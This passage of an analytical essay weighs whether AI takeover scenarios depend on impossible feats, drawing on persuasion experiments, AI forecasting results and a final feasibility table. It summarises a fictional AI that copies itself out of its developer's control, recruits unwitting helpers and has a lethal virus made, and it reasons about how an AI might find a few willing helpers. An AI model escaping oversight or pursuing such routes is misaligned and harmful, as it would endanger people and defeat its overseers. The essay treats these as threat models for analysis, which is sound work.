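Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

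A field experiment suggests that the setting matters even more. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

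Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that influencing people may be harder in the real world than in an experiment.

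This is fairly reassuring about elections, where an AI would have to sway millions of people who are paying little attention, but less so about a takeover that needs only a few helpers. If one person in 10,000 would do a suspicious job for a stranger who paid well, an AI that contacted a million people would find about a hundred. Any of the other 999,900 could report it, so its success might depend on how closely anyone was watching.

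### Testing forecasting

The evidence on forecasting has so far been more favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasting site Metaculus scores AIs and people on the same questions, mostly about geopolitics. By the summer of 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on the site's scale, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. He expected the systems to catch up in about six months if the trend continued.

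In the site's spring tournament, which had about 50 questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. A few months later the same AI dropped to about 40th in the unfinished summer tournament, so luck plays a large part. Preseen's AI beat every human in a separate contest about financial markets. Alexander says the best people and the best AIs are too close to tell apart, with AIs perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

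AI could match people at forecasting and then stop improving, as Narayanan and Kapoor roughly expect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AIs will go far beyond the best humans. He makes three rough guesses at the ceiling, on a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100. For the lowest, he assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistics.

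| Basis for the guess | AI's best possible score | Average probability it gives an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The gain of prediction markets over simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| The gain of the best forecasting team over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The gain of AI over people in chess | 85 | 62% |

Even the highest guess leaves the future mostly uncertain. Still, small advantages add up over many decisions. A gambler who wins 54% of even-money bets has a better than 99% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets. A company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

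Alexander thinks another year or two of results should settle whether AI forecasters level off near the best humans. If they do, that will support the view that some important skills have low ceilings, but step 4 will still fail. Generals and politicians have seized power without forecasting better than a professional, because they could watch what happened and change their plans.

### Taking over without new technology

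People also underestimate what ordinary intelligence can do. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives two examples that bear on controlling an AI. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from a Mexican prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers by telephone to surrender.

Readers of the essay objected to both examples. Guzmán had suitcases of cash to bribe the guards and a brother outside who managed the business. The robbers may have seen that surrender was their best option, in which case Voss persuaded them to act in their own interest. One reader suggested a better case, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards in the early 1880s and used them to reach a terrorist group outside. He had little to offer them, and courts later punished guards who had helped him. His case shows that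 someone can persuade others to act against their own interest, but not that anyone could do it reliably.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a takeover that mostly uses means of this sort. Their fictional AI, Sable, copies itself out of its developer's control, obtains money and recruits people who don't know whom they are working for. It then has a virus made that causes cancer in many of the people it infects. The survivors give AI more and more computing power to design treatments, and robots replace the workers who died. Sable develops molecular machines only later, so a reader who rejects every speculative technology at the end of the book still has to rebut the earlier chapters.

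Nothing in those earlier chapters violates a known law of physics. People steal money and hire strangers every day, and smallpox, a natural virus, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. But no known disease has come close to killing everyone. An AI would also have to design a virus that behaved as intended with few or no tests on people, and hide the work from anyone who might stop it. These are serious reasons to doubt that the plan is feasible, but they have very little to do with physical impossibility.

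Kapoor and colleagues expect slower change for a different reason. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will adapt much more slowly and so set the pace at which society is transformed. This is persuasive for hospitals, courts and companies, which need permission, training and trust before they change how they work. It applies less to an AI that breaks the rules, because it wouldn't wait for permission. Slow adoption would still help by keeping power stations and weapons out of AI's control for longer. Besides delay, Kapoor and colleagues point to society's ability to withstand shocks, which they call the most neglected defence.

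### The same test for ending ageing

Hopeful predictions, such as a cure for ageing, need the same scrutiny. The second law of thermodynamics does not rule out such a cure, and bowhead whales, which are also mammals, can live for more than 200 years.

Even if medicine stopped people's risk of death from rising with age, they would not be literally immortal, because accidents, murder and new diseases would still kill them eventually. In rich countries, a healthy young adult's chance of dying in a given year is about one in 1,000 or less. If medicine held everyone's risk at one in 1,000 for ever, people would live for another 1,000 years on average, and half would die within about 700.

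Distinguishing physical limits from relative advantage makes a cure look harder than a takeover. An attacker only has to do better than the defenders, and can use any method that works. A doctor has to meet a fixed standard, which is to keep the patient alive, healthy and recognisably the same person. An AI far better than every human biologist might still fail to meet that standard.

Suppose an AI has ten ways to attack, each with a 20% chance of success. If the chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one attack will work. Suppose also that ageing has ten causes and the AI has an 80% chance of fixing each. Its chance of fixing all ten is only 11%. Real chances are not independent, since one good defence might stop several attacks and one discovery might treat several causes. Fixing half the causes could also give people many more healthy years, whereas a partly successful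 takeover might only alert everyone.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence would quickly solve problems such as how cells age. He argues that this work also takes slow experiments, but he does not show how many of them AI could avoid. Kapoor and colleagues start from the slowness of clinical trials and ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulations.

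### Which feats a takeover would need

The table groups feats from both hopeful and frightening predictions by what is known about them. The last column gives the test for step 4, which holds only if every route to a takeover includes something from the forbidden group.

| Status | Feat | Would an AI need it to overpower people? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by known physics or by logic | Running a machine with no source of energy | No |
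| Forbidden by known physics or by logic | Commanding distant machines faster than light | No |
| Forbidden by known physics or by logic | Deciding for every program whether it will halt | No |
| Unknown | Persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests | No, if a few willing helpers are enough |
| Unknown | Forecasting elections and wars far better than the best human teams | No, though it would help |
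| Unknown | Reversing ageing in a whole person | No |
| Unknown, but probably permitted | Building diamond-like objects with molecular factories | Only in some scenarios |
| Permitted but distant | Surrounding the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors | No |
| Permitted but distant | Running nearly all factories, farms and power stations with robots | Probably, if it is to survive without people |
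| Already done by people or nature | Producing a virus or toxin that kills many of those exposed | In some scenarios |
| Already done by people or nature | Seizing control of a country from a position of weakness | Something similar, on a much larger scale |
| Already done by AI | Changing opinions in text conversations better than expert humans | It would help |
| Already done by AI | Finding a serious flaw in a cryptographic scheme that experts had reviewed | It would help |
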